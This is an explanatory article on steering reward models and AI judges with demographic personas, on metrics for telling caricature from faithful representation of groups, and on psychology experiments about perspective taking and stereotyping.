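# Persona steering of preference models: caricature or representation?

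## What does it mean to steer a preference model with a persona?

Developers of language models need far more judgments about which of two outputs people would prefer than they could collect by asking people. They therefore use preference models, whose scores or comparisons stand in for human preferences. Persona steering means adding a description of a person or group to such a model's input, for example an instruction to answer as a Black woman with a college degree, without changing the model's weights (the numbers set during training). The aim is for the model's judgments to match those of the people described.

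Preference models come in two main kinds. A reward model learns from human comparisons to score each response. An AI judge is a language model given written instructions to rate or compare texts in place of human raters.

### Reward models and AI judges

A reward model is trained on comparisons in which someone reads a prompt and two responses and marks the response they prefer. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen response need not be correct, only preferred to the other. Some raters also record how strongly they prefer it, on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce this to a win or loss before training.

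The developers then take a language model and add a small output layer that returns a single number for a prompt and response together. Call the numbers for two responses to the same prompt r1 and r2. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, turns them into a probability:

P(y1 preferred to y2) = exp(r1) / (exp(r1) + exp(r2))

Suppose the first response scores 2 and the second scores 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, so the probability that a rater prefers the first is 7.39/10.11, or 0.73. Training adjusts the weights so that the formula gives high probabilities to the choices raters made. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability of the rater's choice. Here it is 0.31 if the rater picked the first response and 1.31 if the rater picked the second.

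Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 0.73. A persona sits in the prompt, which both responses share, and it steers the preference only if it changes that gap. If adding it raises both scores by five points, the preference stays the same. If the scores with the persona came to 1.5 and 2, the probability would fall to 0.38 and the model would prefer the second response.

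Developers can use the finished reward model to score several generated responses and keep the best, which is known as best-of-N sampling. They can also use its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a language model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This training can pass any bias in the reward model on to the language model.

An AI judge does not need to be trained on its own set of comparisons. Lambert reproduces a well-known judge prompt from MT-Bench, an early test of chatbots. The prompt instructs the judge to evaluate impartially, consider qualities such as accuracy and depth, avoid favouring a response for its length or position, and answer A, B or tie. Other judges rate one text at a time. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) gave models a Reddit comment and five lettered options, from "not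 offensive at all" to "very offensive". They recorded the probability that the model assigned to each letter, which gives a distribution over the options instead of a single verdict.

People mainly use AI judges for evaluation, to compare systems and label data in bulk. AI judges can also produce the comparisons used to train a reward model. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model picks the better of two responses based on a written principle, and those picks become training data. A persona takes much the same place in the prompt as the principle, but describes a person instead of a standard.

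Price explains much of the appeal. Lambert puts one human preference label in 2026 at about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and one label from an AI judge at under a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but a lot of bias. Bias is the harder problem to fix, because collecting more labels reduces the effect of noise but doesn't correct a mistake the judge makes every time.

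### One score for people who disagree

Raters judge responses under instructions and time pressure and within a particular culture, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that two reasonable raters may disagree. A standard reward model gives each response a single score, so it cannot represent that disagreement. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer a blunt response and 40 prefer a warm one. The best-fitting gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41, which corresponds to a 0.6 probability that the blunt response is preferred. The gap would be the same if all 100 raters each chose the blunt response six times in ten. In either case, a system that always picks the top-scoring response will give everyone the blunt one.

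Pooling the raters is therefore less neutral than it looks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares the resulting score to a hidden social welfare function, a rule for weighing people's interests against one another that nobody openly chose. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when raters differ in ways the data do not record, the rule standard preference learning follows is the Borda count, a voting method in which an option earns a point from each voter for every rival that voter ranks below it.

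The Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose 55 raters rank three responses A, B, C, and 45 rank them B, C, A. Each first place earns two points and each second place earns one, so A gets 110 points and B gets 145 (55 + 90). B wins, although 55 of the 100 raters rank A first.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They wrote that the model followed the preferences of their hired labelers and of the researchers who wrote the labelers' instructions, and that no system could match everyone's preferences at once. They suggested that one way forward was to build models that users could condition on a group's preferences, including models "prompted to represent different groups".

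The alternative is to recruit raters from each group. At Lambert's prices, 10,000 comparisons from a single group would cost at least $10,000 and possibly more than $100,000, compared with less than $100 for an AI judge with a persona. Having too few raters can also be an obstacle. Occhipinti and colleagues worked with existing ratings from several hundred people and had to leave out Hispanic raters, non-binary raters and those who had not finished high school because the data included too few of them. They also limited each profile to two attributes because narrower groups had too few people for comparison. A prompt can describe a narrower group without any ratings from its members, for example by adding "aged 60 to 69" to "a Black woman with a college degree".

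### Three ways to write the persona

Most prompts of this kind follow one of three patterns, which Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, set side by side when they compared language models with American survey respondents. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, later applied the same patterns to reward models. For someone who lives in the southern United States, Yang's wording comes out as follows:

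| Form | Text placed before the question |
|---|---|
| First-person biography | "I currently reside in the South." |
| Instruction to portray | "Answer the following question as if you currently resided in the South." |
| Survey question answered in advance | "Which part of the United States do you currently live in? South." |

A short notice introduces the biography as a self-description. The survey form borrows its wording from the Pew Research Center, the American polling organisation whose surveys supplied the questions, and contains no request to imitate anybody. The portrayal form makes that request explicitly. Santurkar and colleagues likened it to a crowdsourcing design by Kambhatla and colleagues, a slightly awkward precedent given that their paper was titled *Surfacing Racial Stereotypes through Identity Portrayal*.

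In their main prompt, Occhipinti and colleagues addressed the judge in the second person with a profile line, which included statements such as "You are 35 to 39 years old", and then asked the question about the comment. Their comparison prompt omitted only the profile line, so comparing the two isolates the persona's effect. A model's answers without a persona are its unsteered default.

A reward model returns scores instead of answers, so the procedure needs one more step. Yang combined the persona text with a survey question and one possible answer, obtained a reward, and repeated this for every possible answer. An extension of the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options then converts the rewards into shares. For example, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for three answers become 67, 24 and 9 percent.

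### One person, an average or a whole distribution

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) tests whether those shares match the opinions of a demographic group as a whole, although it adopts a definition of a persona as a "natural language portrayal of an imagined individual" who belongs to that group. It is easy to miss that the prompt describes one person while the results are compared with a population.

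An example from Occhipinti and colleagues shows how much the possible targets can differ. Four men and four women rated how offensive a Reddit comment about abortion laws was on the five-point scale. Two men chose the second point and two chose the third. Two women chose the lowest point, one chose the third and one chose the highest. If the scale runs from 0 to 1 in equal steps, both groups average 0.375.

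- **One person's preference.** The woman who found the comment very offensive and the two who found it harmless are all women. "Answer as a woman" cannot tell a model which of them to match, so a demographic profile alone is a poor tool for this target.
- **The group's average.** A model that returned 0.375 for men and for women would be right both times. It would also give a rating that none of the eight people gave.
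- **The group distribution**, meaning the share of a group's real members who give each possible answer. Here the men and women differ sharply, because the men cluster near the middle while the women split between the ends.

Eight raters are far too few to draw conclusions about men and women in general, but the same arithmetic applies to any number of raters. The choice of target matters in practice because a moderator can't learn from the average whether a sizeable minority of women would find a comment very offensive. To estimate a group's distribution from a real survey, Santurkar and colleagues counted the group members' answers and applied the survey's weights, which correct for some kinds of people being over- or under-represented in the sample.

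The research literature has terms for some of this, but they only roughly match the three targets. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls a model steerably pluralistic if a user can faithfully steer it to reflect a given perspective, and distributionally pluralistic if its spread of answers matches that of a target population. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes both personalization to a single user and adaptation to a culture as steerable pluralism. A paper that reports success at "steering" may therefore mean steering toward an individual or toward a group, and the reader has to check which.

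Matching the group distribution is also not necessarily good. Santurkar and colleagues give the example of racist views, which a developer may have good reason not to reproduce. But someone who uses a persona to find out what a group thinks needs the match, whatever they do with the answer.

### The group's views or the model's expectations

The words "answer as a woman" contain no information about what any woman thinks, so the model's answer has to come from associations it learned in training. The text behind those associations includes what group members wrote, what outsiders wrote about them, and a good deal of fiction and abuse. The central question about persona steering is therefore whether the model's answers reflect the group's views or the model's expectations about the group.

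Occhipinti and colleagues worry that a persona may activate the stereotypes a model associates with a group instead of the group's own perspective. The two can be hard to tell apart because a stereotype, a belief about what members of a group are like, may be partly accurate. A model that relies on a stereotype will look well informed when the stereotype is right about the group's average. If the stereotype exaggerates a real difference or includes one that doesn't exist, the output becomes a caricature, in which group identity determines the answers more than it does among real people.

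People face a similar difficulty. Psychologists distinguish perspective taking, in which someone imagines another person's viewpoint from what they already know or believe, from perspective getting, in which they learn it from that person, for example by asking. A model given only the name of a group has to do something like perspective taking. The comparison is loose, because a language model's training text may contain far more first-hand testimony than any one person has heard, but in both cases the result depends on the quality of the information they already have.

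Naming a group in the prompt would change a model's answers whether the model had learned the group's real opinions or only clichés about it, so the change alone doesn't show which it learned. Telling the two apart requires the group's own answers to the same questions and a way to measure whether the persona moved the model toward those answers.

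## How can caricature be told from faithful representation?

A model that reacts strongly to a persona may still represent the persona's group poorly. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, compared how well versions of small open models from different stages of training imitated American survey respondents. In six of eight comparisons, the version whose answers moved more with the persona matched the respondents worse. In all six, that version had also had more training, so its responsiveness may not have caused the worse match, but responsiveness was still a poor basis for choosing between versions.

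### The distance between two sets of answers

For answers on an ordered scale, the usual measure is the earth mover's distance (EMD). It is the least total movement needed to turn the model's distribution of answers into the group's, counting each share moved times the number of steps it travels. If every group member answers "not offensive at all" and the model puts all its probability one step higher, the distance is 1. If the model instead puts it all on "very offensive", four steps up, the distance is 4. A measure that ignored the order of the answers would treat both as complete misses.

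To calculate it, add up the shares from the bottom of the scale and compare the running totals:

EMD = |P1 − Q1| + |P2 − Q2| + … + |P(K−1) − Q(K−1)|

K is the number of possible answers. P1 is the model's share for the lowest answer, P2 its share for the lowest two together, and so on, while the Qs are the group's totals. The largest possible distance is K − 1, which Occhipinti and colleagues use to convert the distance into a similarity score between 0 and 1:

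s = 1 − EMD/(K − 1)

They then score the model's similarity to the same group's answers with and without the persona. The change in similarity, Δs, is positive when the persona moves the model toward the group.

The table uses the comment about abortion laws as an example. It shows the share of the eight people who chose each rating, followed by the probability that Llama 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, assigned to that rating. The ratings run from A ("not offensive at all") to E ("very offensive").

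| | A | B | C | D | E | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four men | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Four women | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Llama, no persona | 0 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.62 |
| Llama, man profile | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Llama, woman profile | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.05 |

The men's running totals are 0, 0.5, 1 and 1, and the women's are 0.5, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.75. The gaps are 0.5, 0, 0.25 and 0.25, so the EMD is 1.0 and s is 0.75, even though the two means are identical.

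With the man profile, Llama's running totals are 0.12, 0.58, 0.86 and 0.99. They differ from the men's by 0.12, 0.08, 0.14 and 0.01, giving an EMD of 0.35 and a score of 0.91. With the woman profile, the EMD from the women's ratings is about 1.3 and the score is about 0.67. Without a persona, Llama scores 0.76 against the men and 0.64 against the women. The gain in score, Δs, is therefore about 0.15 with the man profile and 0.03 or 0.04 with the woman profile, depending on rounding.

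Both personas helped as measured by Δs, but the real men and women have the same average, while the averages of Llama's two profiles are 0.31 apart on a scale of length 1. The woman profile gained similarity only because Llama's unsteered default was much too high for everybody, so even a drop that went far too low was an improvement. Δs therefore combines the correction of a general error with any knowledge of the group.

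The score also depends on how many people rated each text. If a group splits evenly between A and E, a model that predicts exactly that split scores 1 against a large sample. Against a single rater, who must have chosen A or E, it scores 0.5, the same as a model that always picks the midpoint. Occhipinti and colleagues had about six ratings per text across all groups, and often just one from a Black or Asian rater. To make the groups comparable, they repeated their comparisons with one randomly chosen rating per group for each text. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), which measures how far groups of raters polarize over a text, found that extra raters add little reliability beyond about 20 per item, a number that few datasets with demographic information approach.

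Vague predictions can also score well. A model that gave each of the five answers a probability of 0.2 would score 0.85 against the four women, far above Llama with the woman profile, without using any information about women or the comment. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore also checked mode accuracy, which gives credit only if the model's most likely answer is the group's most common one, so spreading the probabilities evenly gets no credit. But mode accuracy ignores disagreement within the group, so Llama with the woman profile gets full credit for choosing A even though half the women chose something else.

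### The model's shift against the real difference

A more specific test uses two differences. Group deviation is how far a group's real average lies from the average of all respondents. Induced shift is how far the persona moves the model's average from its unsteered default. If the persona conveys what is distinctive about the group, the two should be about equal. They can come apart in four ways, shown here with invented numbers on a scale from 0 to 1:

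| Group deviation | Induced shift | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| +0.05 | +0.08 | Too large |
| +0.05 | +0.02 | Too small |
| +0.05 | −0.03 | Wrong direction |
| 0 | +0.04 | A shift where no difference exists |

A shift that is too small is between-group shrinkage, the opposite of caricature. The results of Occhipinti and colleagues include at least one example of each failure.

Real groups rarely have exactly the same average, so "no difference" needs a threshold. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) counts a split between groups as spurious if the real groups differ by at most 10 percentage points and the model's versions differ by at least 25. It also records how often the model misidentifies the most extreme group, the mistake that would matter most to someone choosing which group to target.

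This comparison can mislead because the unsteered default isn't the model's estimate of the average person. In the Llama example, neither men nor women deviate from the overall average, so the man profile's shift of −0.26 counts as a failure when judged on shift alone, even though it brought the model almost exactly to the men's real average. Comparing the man and woman profiles directly removes any shift they share, including the correction of a default that was too high, and leaves the 0.31 gap between Llama's men and women. This is probably the fairer test for a small set of groups.

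*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) uses such persona swaps and reports the shift in human standard deviations, the typical spread of people's answers, so that it can be compared with the real group difference. A common alternative, the paired Cohen's d, divides the average shift by how much the shift varies from case to case, so a tiny shift that hardly varies can give a very large d. The two measures can disagree about which attribute moves the model most.

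It is best to report the direction and size of persona effects separately, because a persona can move a model in the right direction but too far. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) found that personas moved models in the right direction in 62 of 80 comparisons on a 40-item values questionnaire, where chance would give 40. But after an adjustment for scale, the shifts were more than three times as large as the corresponding human differences.

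Even a good model won't always match a survey on the direction of group differences, because sampling error makes two samples of real people disagree sometimes. When Zhou and colleagues split their human respondents into halves, the halves agreed on the direction 95 percent of the time. The models got it right 57 to 70 percent of the time, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Making the models' probabilities less extreme greatly improved their fit to the survey but could not raise this rate, because the adjustment leaves the order of the groups on each question unchanged.

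Averaging results across groups can also hide a persona's effects. If a persona raises s by 0.03 for one group and lowers it by 0.03 for another, the mean effect is zero and the persona looks harmless. Occhipinti and colleagues found roughly this pattern in models trained to follow instructions, but only when they reported each group separately.

### How much of the variation group membership explains

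Eta-squared, a standard statistic, measures caricature almost directly. It is the variance between group averages divided by the total variance in answers, so it is 0 if every group has the same average and 1 if you can predict someone's answer exactly from their group. Chen and colleagues calculate it for people and for the model, then subtract the human value from the model's. They call the result a stereotyping index, although a positive value shows only that identity affects the model's answers too much, regardless of the belief behind the effect.

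Eta-squared, the share of variation explained by gender, is 0 for the eight raters because the men's and women's averages are equal. If Llama's two profiles are treated as groups of equal size, the variance between their averages is 0.024 and the total variance is 0.058, so gender explains 42 percent of the variation in the model's answers.

Eta-squared compares averages, so it doesn't capture how much more divided the four women were than the four men. Chen and colleagues also use Cramér's V, which measures any association between group and answer, regardless of the order of the answers. On this one comment, V is 0.82 for the people and 0.73 for Llama, which would reverse the verdict. The reversal mostly shows the problem with tiny samples, since V cannot fall below zero and chance differences between four men and four women therefore push it upward. Chen and colleagues drew their human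 figures from surveys with thousands of respondents, where this matters much less.

A high explained share can also come from a model whose answers hardly vary at all. Suppose every man in a simulation answers 0.50 and every woman 0.51. Gender explains all of the variation, but there is almost none to explain. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, deal with this by putting the result on a human scale:

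absolute explained variance = explained share × (variance of model answers / variance of human answers)

In the Llama example, this lowers the figure from 42 percent to 26 percent of the human variance. Suchecki and Florès applied the measure to 14,000 simulated respondents, each given 31 attributes of a real participant in the European Social Survey. The attributes included 21 personal values, so the profiles were much richer than demographic ones.

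| | Share of own variation explained by persona | Absolute explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.192 | 0.192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.695 | 0.617 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.731 | 0.468 |

GPT-5-mini's answers appear more closely tied to the persona in the middle column than in the last because they varied only about 60 percent as much as people's answers. By either measure, the persona was more than twice as strongly tied to the model's answers as to those of the people it described.

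None of this shows up in a check of the whole population. Chen and colleagues found one model whose overall spread of answers was almost identical to that of Americans, but demographics explained too much of that spread. A simulation that swapped the answers of two equally large groups would match the population perfectly while misrepresenting both groups.

Checking each group's fit separately is better but can still miss shrinkage, as Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Cultural Divergence Preservation* using real survey data. They measured how far each country's answers lay from the average of all the countries, and expressed a simulation's total as a percentage of the human total. A result below 100 means the differences between countries have shrunk, and one above 100 means they have grown. When they moved every country's human answers 20 percent of the way toward the average,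 only 62 percent of the original divergence remained. But the error this added to each country's fit was about 0.5 percent of what language models typically show, so an ordinary fit score would hardly change.

The percentage doesn't measure direction, so it would stay at 100 if two countries swapped places. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) partly fills that gap by testing whether the pairs of groups that disagree most among people are also furthest apart in the model. The correlation between human and model distances was weak or negative for most of the models and tasks it covers.

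### Answers that go together

A model can match a group's overall answers to every question and still combine those answers in ways that no one in the group does. Suppose half of a group supports policy A and half supports policy B. The same people might support both, or every supporter of one might oppose the other. Support for each policy would be the same either way, even though the group's politics would be very different.

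Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, tested for this with the World Values Survey, an international survey of social and political attitudes. They calculated the average answer to each question for ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. They then worked out which questions' averages rose and fell together across the groups, and correlated that pattern with a model's. Two random halves of the human data correlated at 0.999, and scrambled data at about zero. A small model with persona prompts reached 0.158. A version of the same model trained on Reddit posts from the groups reached only 0.090, although it had matched the answers to individual questions better for eight of the ten groups.

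Both methods scored so close to the scrambled data that which one did better matters less than how badly both did. The test compares group averages, so it can show whether groups that score high on one question score high on another, but not whether individuals combine their views realistically. Testing that would require a model to answer the whole survey as one person, with each answer depending on the earlier ones.

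### Caricature in free text

All of these measures require answers that a researcher can count. For open-ended writing, *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) proposed a method that compares a model's outputs with other outputs from the same model. The paper tested the method on GPT-4, so its scores describe an older model.

The method needs three sets of texts, 100 of each in their experiments. The target texts have a persona and a topic, for example a nonbinary person's forum comment on computers and electronics. The no-persona texts have the same topic but come from "a person". The no-topic texts have the persona and nothing to discuss. Two tests follow:

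1. **Individuation.** A classifier learns to tell target texts from no-persona texts and then sorts examples it has not seen before. If it does no better than chance, the persona has made no detectable difference and there is no caricature to find. In an interview format it was right more than 95 percent of the time for every persona, so this step ruled nothing out.
2. **Exaggeration.** The researchers find the words that distinguish no-topic texts from no-persona texts. They use them to build an axis running from the topic to the persona, and measure how closely each set of texts aligns with it.

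The exaggeration score places the target texts between the other two sets:

exaggeration = (target − no-persona) / (no-topic − no-persona)

If the alignments were 0.4 for the target texts, 0.1 for the no-persona texts and 0.5 for the no-topic texts, the score would be (0.4 − 0.1)/(0.5 − 0.1), or 0.75. The comment would be three quarters of the way from ordinary talk about computers to a generic statement of identity. GPT-4's comments did shift in that direction for the nonbinary persona, for which it wrote about identity, while for the unnamed "person" it wrote about electronics.

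The method uses no human answers, so it can be used where no survey exists, but this also limits what it can establish. If members of a group really did bring their identity into a topic more than other people do, a faithful simulation of them would also score high. Cheng and colleagues therefore describe their scores as measuring susceptibility to caricature. A low score doesn't rule out stereotypes. When asked to write as a woman with no topic given, GPT-4 produced a happy review of a new vacuum cleaner. The texts for that persona contained various gender stereotypes, yet their exaggeration scores were among the lowest in the study.

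## Does taking another person's perspective reduce stereotyping or increase it?

Psychologists asked people to imagine life as a member of another group well before anyone asked language models to do the same. In the best-known experiments, people who did this stereotyped less. In later ones, they sometimes stereotyped more. Which happens seems to depend on what people know or notice about the person they are imagining.

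### A day in the life of an elderly man

*Perspective-Taking* (Galinsky and Moskowitz, 2000) reports three experiments with undergraduates. In the first, 37 students looked at a photograph of an older man sitting near a newspaper stand and spent about five minutes writing about a typical day in his life. A third got no further instructions. The experimenters told another third to avoid stereotypes and the rest to imagine the day "as if you were that person, looking at the world through his eyes".

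Two raters scored each essay from 1 to 9 for how stereotypical and how favourable it was. After 15 minutes of arithmetic, the students did a lexical decision task, pressing a key to show whether letters flashed on a screen formed an English word. People recognise a word faster when a related idea is already active in their minds. Other students had rated "lonely" and "forgetful" among the traits most typical of elderly men, so quick responses to these words suggest that the stereotype is active.

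| Instruction | How stereotypical (1–9) | How favourable (1–9) | Time to recognise stereotype words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 | 5.2 | 510 ms |
| Avoid stereotypes | 5.4 | 5.8 | 451 ms |
| Take his perspective | 4.4 | 6.8 | 529 ms |

Students who tried to suppress the stereotype kept some of it out of their essays, but it was more active in their minds afterwards. Students who instead took the person's perspective kept it out without making it more active.

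The evidence that perspective taking makes a stereotype less active than doing nothing does is much weaker. The main statistical test compared the suppressors with the other two groups combined, so it did not test the 19-millisecond difference between perspective takers and students given no instructions. Each group also had only 12 or 13 people. In a separate experiment with a Black target, Galinsky and Moskowitz found that perspective takers recognised stereotype words about as fast as students who had written no essay, so perspective taking seems more likely to have left the stereotype unchanged than to have weakened it.

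The students then wrote about a second elderly man, this time without instructions. The perspective takers still wrote less stereotypical essays than the students who had never had instructions (4.3 against 6.1). A third photograph showed a young African American man, and the three groups' essays about him did not differ reliably. Essays in all three groups scored low, 2.6 on average, and students said afterwards that they had been careful not to stereotype him. The exercise therefore had little room to reduce stereotyping further.

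### Seeing oneself in the other person

The second experiment was designed to find an explanation. Before writing the same essay, 82 students rated themselves on 90 traits from 1 to 7. After the essay and some unrelated questionnaires, they rated "the elderly" on the same traits. Five of the traits were part of the stereotype: weak, dependent, dull, a worrier and (scored in reverse) self-reliant. Perspective takers gave the elderly an average of 3.99 on these five, compared with 4.53 from students without instructions and 4.35 from suppressors.

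Galinsky and Moskowitz used the other 85 traits to measure self-other overlap, meaning how closely a person's picture of someone else matches their picture of themselves:

average gap = (|self1 − elderly1| + |self2 − elderly2| + … + |self85 − elderly85|) / 85

If a student rates herself 6 on a trait and the elderly 4, the gap on that trait is 2. A smaller average gap means more overlap between how students rate themselves and how they rate the elderly. The average was 1.66 for perspective takers and 1.91 for students without instructions. Perspective takers had smaller gaps on unflattering traits as well as flattering ones, which makes it less likely that they were just being nice.

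The researchers propose that imagining yourself in the man's place brings your ideas about yourself to mind. You then tend to make sense of him through either those ideas or the stereotype, whichever is more active. Once the researchers adjusted for overlap, the three groups no longer differed reliably in how much they stereotyped the elderly (p = 0.15). This fits the explanation but falls well short of proving it, since both measures came from the same questionnaire and nobody had varied overlap on its own.

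The students stereotyped the elderly less because they described elderly people as more like students. The students hadn't heard from any elderly people, so there is no particular reason to think the new picture was more accurate than the old one.

The third experiment used groups that had no existing stereotype. Forty students estimated numbers of dots on a screen, and the computer told all of them that they were overestimators. Ten then wrote about a day in the life of an underestimator, ten recalled a time when they had underestimated something, ten wrote about how the two groups were alike, and ten did nothing. All forty then rated both groups on ten desirable traits, such as honesty and kindness, giving each group a total between 10 and 70.

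| Task | Own group | Other group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8 | 42.8 | 10.0 |
| Describe similarities | 45.6 | 41.2 | 4.4 |
| Recall underestimating | 48.8 | 42.2 | 6.6 |
| Take an underestimator's perspective | 47.8 | 47.0 | 0.8 |

Only the perspective takers rated the two groups about equally. Galinsky and Moskowitz attribute this to a better opinion of the other group, but that explains only about half of the change. Compared with the students who did nothing, perspective takers rated the other group 4.2 points higher and their own group 5.0 points lower. A second measure, in which students rated how positive each trait was when applied to each group, supports Galinsky and Moskowitz's explanation better, because ratings of the students' own group did not differ reliably between tasks. Each condition had only ten people, so it is hard to conclude more.

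These findings don't show whether perspective taking reduces stereotyping or just makes people more generous. The stereotype of the elderly is mostly unflattering, so either would produce the same result. *Stupid Doctors and Smart Construction Workers* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2013) distinguished between them by including groups with flattering stereotypes. If perspective taking worked through generosity, people should stereotype doctors more after imagining life as one. In three studies, perspective takers stereotyped less whether the stereotype was good or bad, and a final study traced the effect to self-other overlap. Perspective takers also had less positive attitudes toward the positively stereotyped targets. Overlap would have this effect if people see themselves as somewhere in the middle, since it would raise their opinion of a labourer and lower their opinion of a doctor.

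### When the target fits the stereotype

Skorinko and Sinclair (2013), in *Perspective taking can increase stereotyping*, tested whether the effect of perspective taking depends on how clearly the other person fits a stereotype. In the first of their four experiments, participants who took the perspective of an elderly man by a newspaper stand, who fitted the stereotype of old people only ambiguously, stereotyped less than people who had not taken a perspective. Participants who took the perspective of an elderly person who clearly fitted the stereotype, for instance by being sick, stereotyped more than people who had not.

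So the same exercise had opposite effects depending on the target. The second experiment suggested why: when a stereotype stands out in the moment, people use it as the basis for the perspective they imagine. This resembles anchoring, in which someone starts from whatever information is at hand and adjusts too little. For example, people imagining an elderly man's morning would naturally draw on their own mornings if he could be almost anyone, but on what they already believe about frail old men if he is visibly frail.

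An experiment in Skorinko's doctoral dissertation, *Perspective Taking and Stereotyping* (2007), tests this idea more directly. Every participant saw the same ambiguous elderly man. Beforehand, a third of them saw words from the stereotype of the elderly, a third saw words related to the self, and a third saw negative words. Perspective takers who had seen the stereotype words stereotyped more. Since everyone saw the same man, the difference came from what was on their minds when they started imagining his perspective. The experiment also gave preliminary evidence that differences in self-other overlap might explain the result. If so, the same process can either increase or decrease stereotyping.

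Skorinko and Sinclair's third experiment tested another possible explanation, that any unflattering detail sours people on the target. Negative information unrelated to the stereotype did not have a similar effect. The word ratings that Galinsky and Moskowitz collected for their lexical decision task illustrate the distinction. Students rated "scheming" and "deceptive" among the traits least typical of elderly men. These words are at least as unflattering as "forgetful", but they don't bring the stereotype to mind. Skorinko and Sinclair's fourth experiment extended the findings to overweight people, so the pattern is not limited to old age.

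*Perspective-taking undermines stereotype maintenance processes* (Todd, Galinsky and Bodenhausen, 2012) also fits this account. It found that perspective taking works mainly through information that contradicts a stereotype and has little effect on how people treat information that agrees with it. A target who always confirms the stereotype provides no contradicting information.

The overlap between self and other can also lead people to take on the other person's traits. *Perspective-takers behave more stereotypically* (Galinsky, Wang and Ku, 2008) reports nine studies in which perspective takers adopted the stereotypical traits of the person they imagined. People did better on an analytic task after taking a professor's perspective and worse after taking a cheerleader's. They also competed less after imagining an elderly person than after imagining an African American. Imagining a professor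 could not have taught anyone analytic skill, so the exercise made people act more on the idea they already had of what professors are like.

### Attitudes, behaviour and whole groups

Most of these experiments were small, but *Do You See What I See?* (Buonaiuto, 2024), a doctoral thesis, pooled 147 experimental studies from 89 papers, with 21,841 participants in total. It reports effects as Hedges' g, the difference between the perspective takers' average and the control group's, divided by the typical spread of individual scores. For attitudes toward the other group, g was 0.19. If scores follow a bell curve, this means the average perspective taker had a better attitude than about 58 percent of the control group, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. For behaviour, such as donating money or sitting closer to someone, g was 0.09 and not reliably different from zero.

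Buonaiuto also separated instructions to imagine being a member of the group from instructions to imagine how a member of the group feels. Imagine-self instructions had no reliable effect on attitudes and behaviour. This is in tension with the classic result, because Buonaiuto's example of a typical imagine-self instruction is the one Galinsky and Moskowitz gave their students.

It doesn't refute them, though, since an attitude is not a stereotype. Wang, Ku and colleagues found that people stereotyped a group less but also liked it less. People can also like a group more without stereotyping it less. *Perspective-taking increases emotionality and empathy but does not reduce harmful biases* (Sherman, Cupo and Mithlo, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which a Black student talked about his difficulties at college. Listeners who took his perspective blamed his circumstances more than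 other listeners did, but blamed his character just as much. Their favourable attitudes toward Black people increased, while their unfavourable ones didn't change. Measuring attitudes or stereotypes also doesn't show whether people are accurate, since someone can like a group, avoid every cliché about it and still be wrong about what its members think.

Sherman and colleagues' own study more directly examines what people invent. They showed Edward Curtis's portraits of American Indians, taken between 1903 and 1928, to students in a laboratory and visitors at the Autry Museum in Los Angeles. They asked some participants to imagine themselves living in the sitters' world. All participants described each portrait and their reactions to it. Without knowing who had received which instructions, the researchers marked descriptions that contained a "conventional narrative", roughly a ready-made story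 about the sitter that nothing in the photograph supported. One participant wrote, "Old, poor, painstaking, experienced, she seems to have a hard life."

| | No instruction | Perspective taking |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory: conventional narrative | 40% | 60% |
| Museum: conventional narrative | 48% | 39% |
| Laboratory: emotional language | 60% | 72% |
| Museum: emotional language | 72% | 75% |

In the laboratory, students who took the sitters' perspective wrote about them with more feeling and also made up more about them, while museum visitors who did so made up less. The two settings differed in too many ways to say why the results differed. The students saw each of 15 portraits for eight seconds and wrote their answers. The visitors, who were 56 years old on average, looked at each of four portraits for a minute and spoke theirs.

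The difference is also less certain than it looks, because the statistical test treated almost 2,000 descriptions as independent when they came from 175 people, and one person's answers tend to be similar. A simpler count of stereotypical words showed no reliable difference between the instructions in either setting. The safest reading is that perspective taking did not reliably reduce the bias, even where it made people more emotionally engaged.

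A change of mind about one person doesn't always spread to that person's group. In Galinsky and Moskowitz's second experiment, students wrote about one elderly man and then described the elderly in general less stereotypically. In the two studies reported in *Reducing automatic intergroup bias through perspective taking* (2023), people found the target more likeable and more similar to themselves, and their automatic reactions to the target also changed. However, none of these changes extended to the target's ethnic group.

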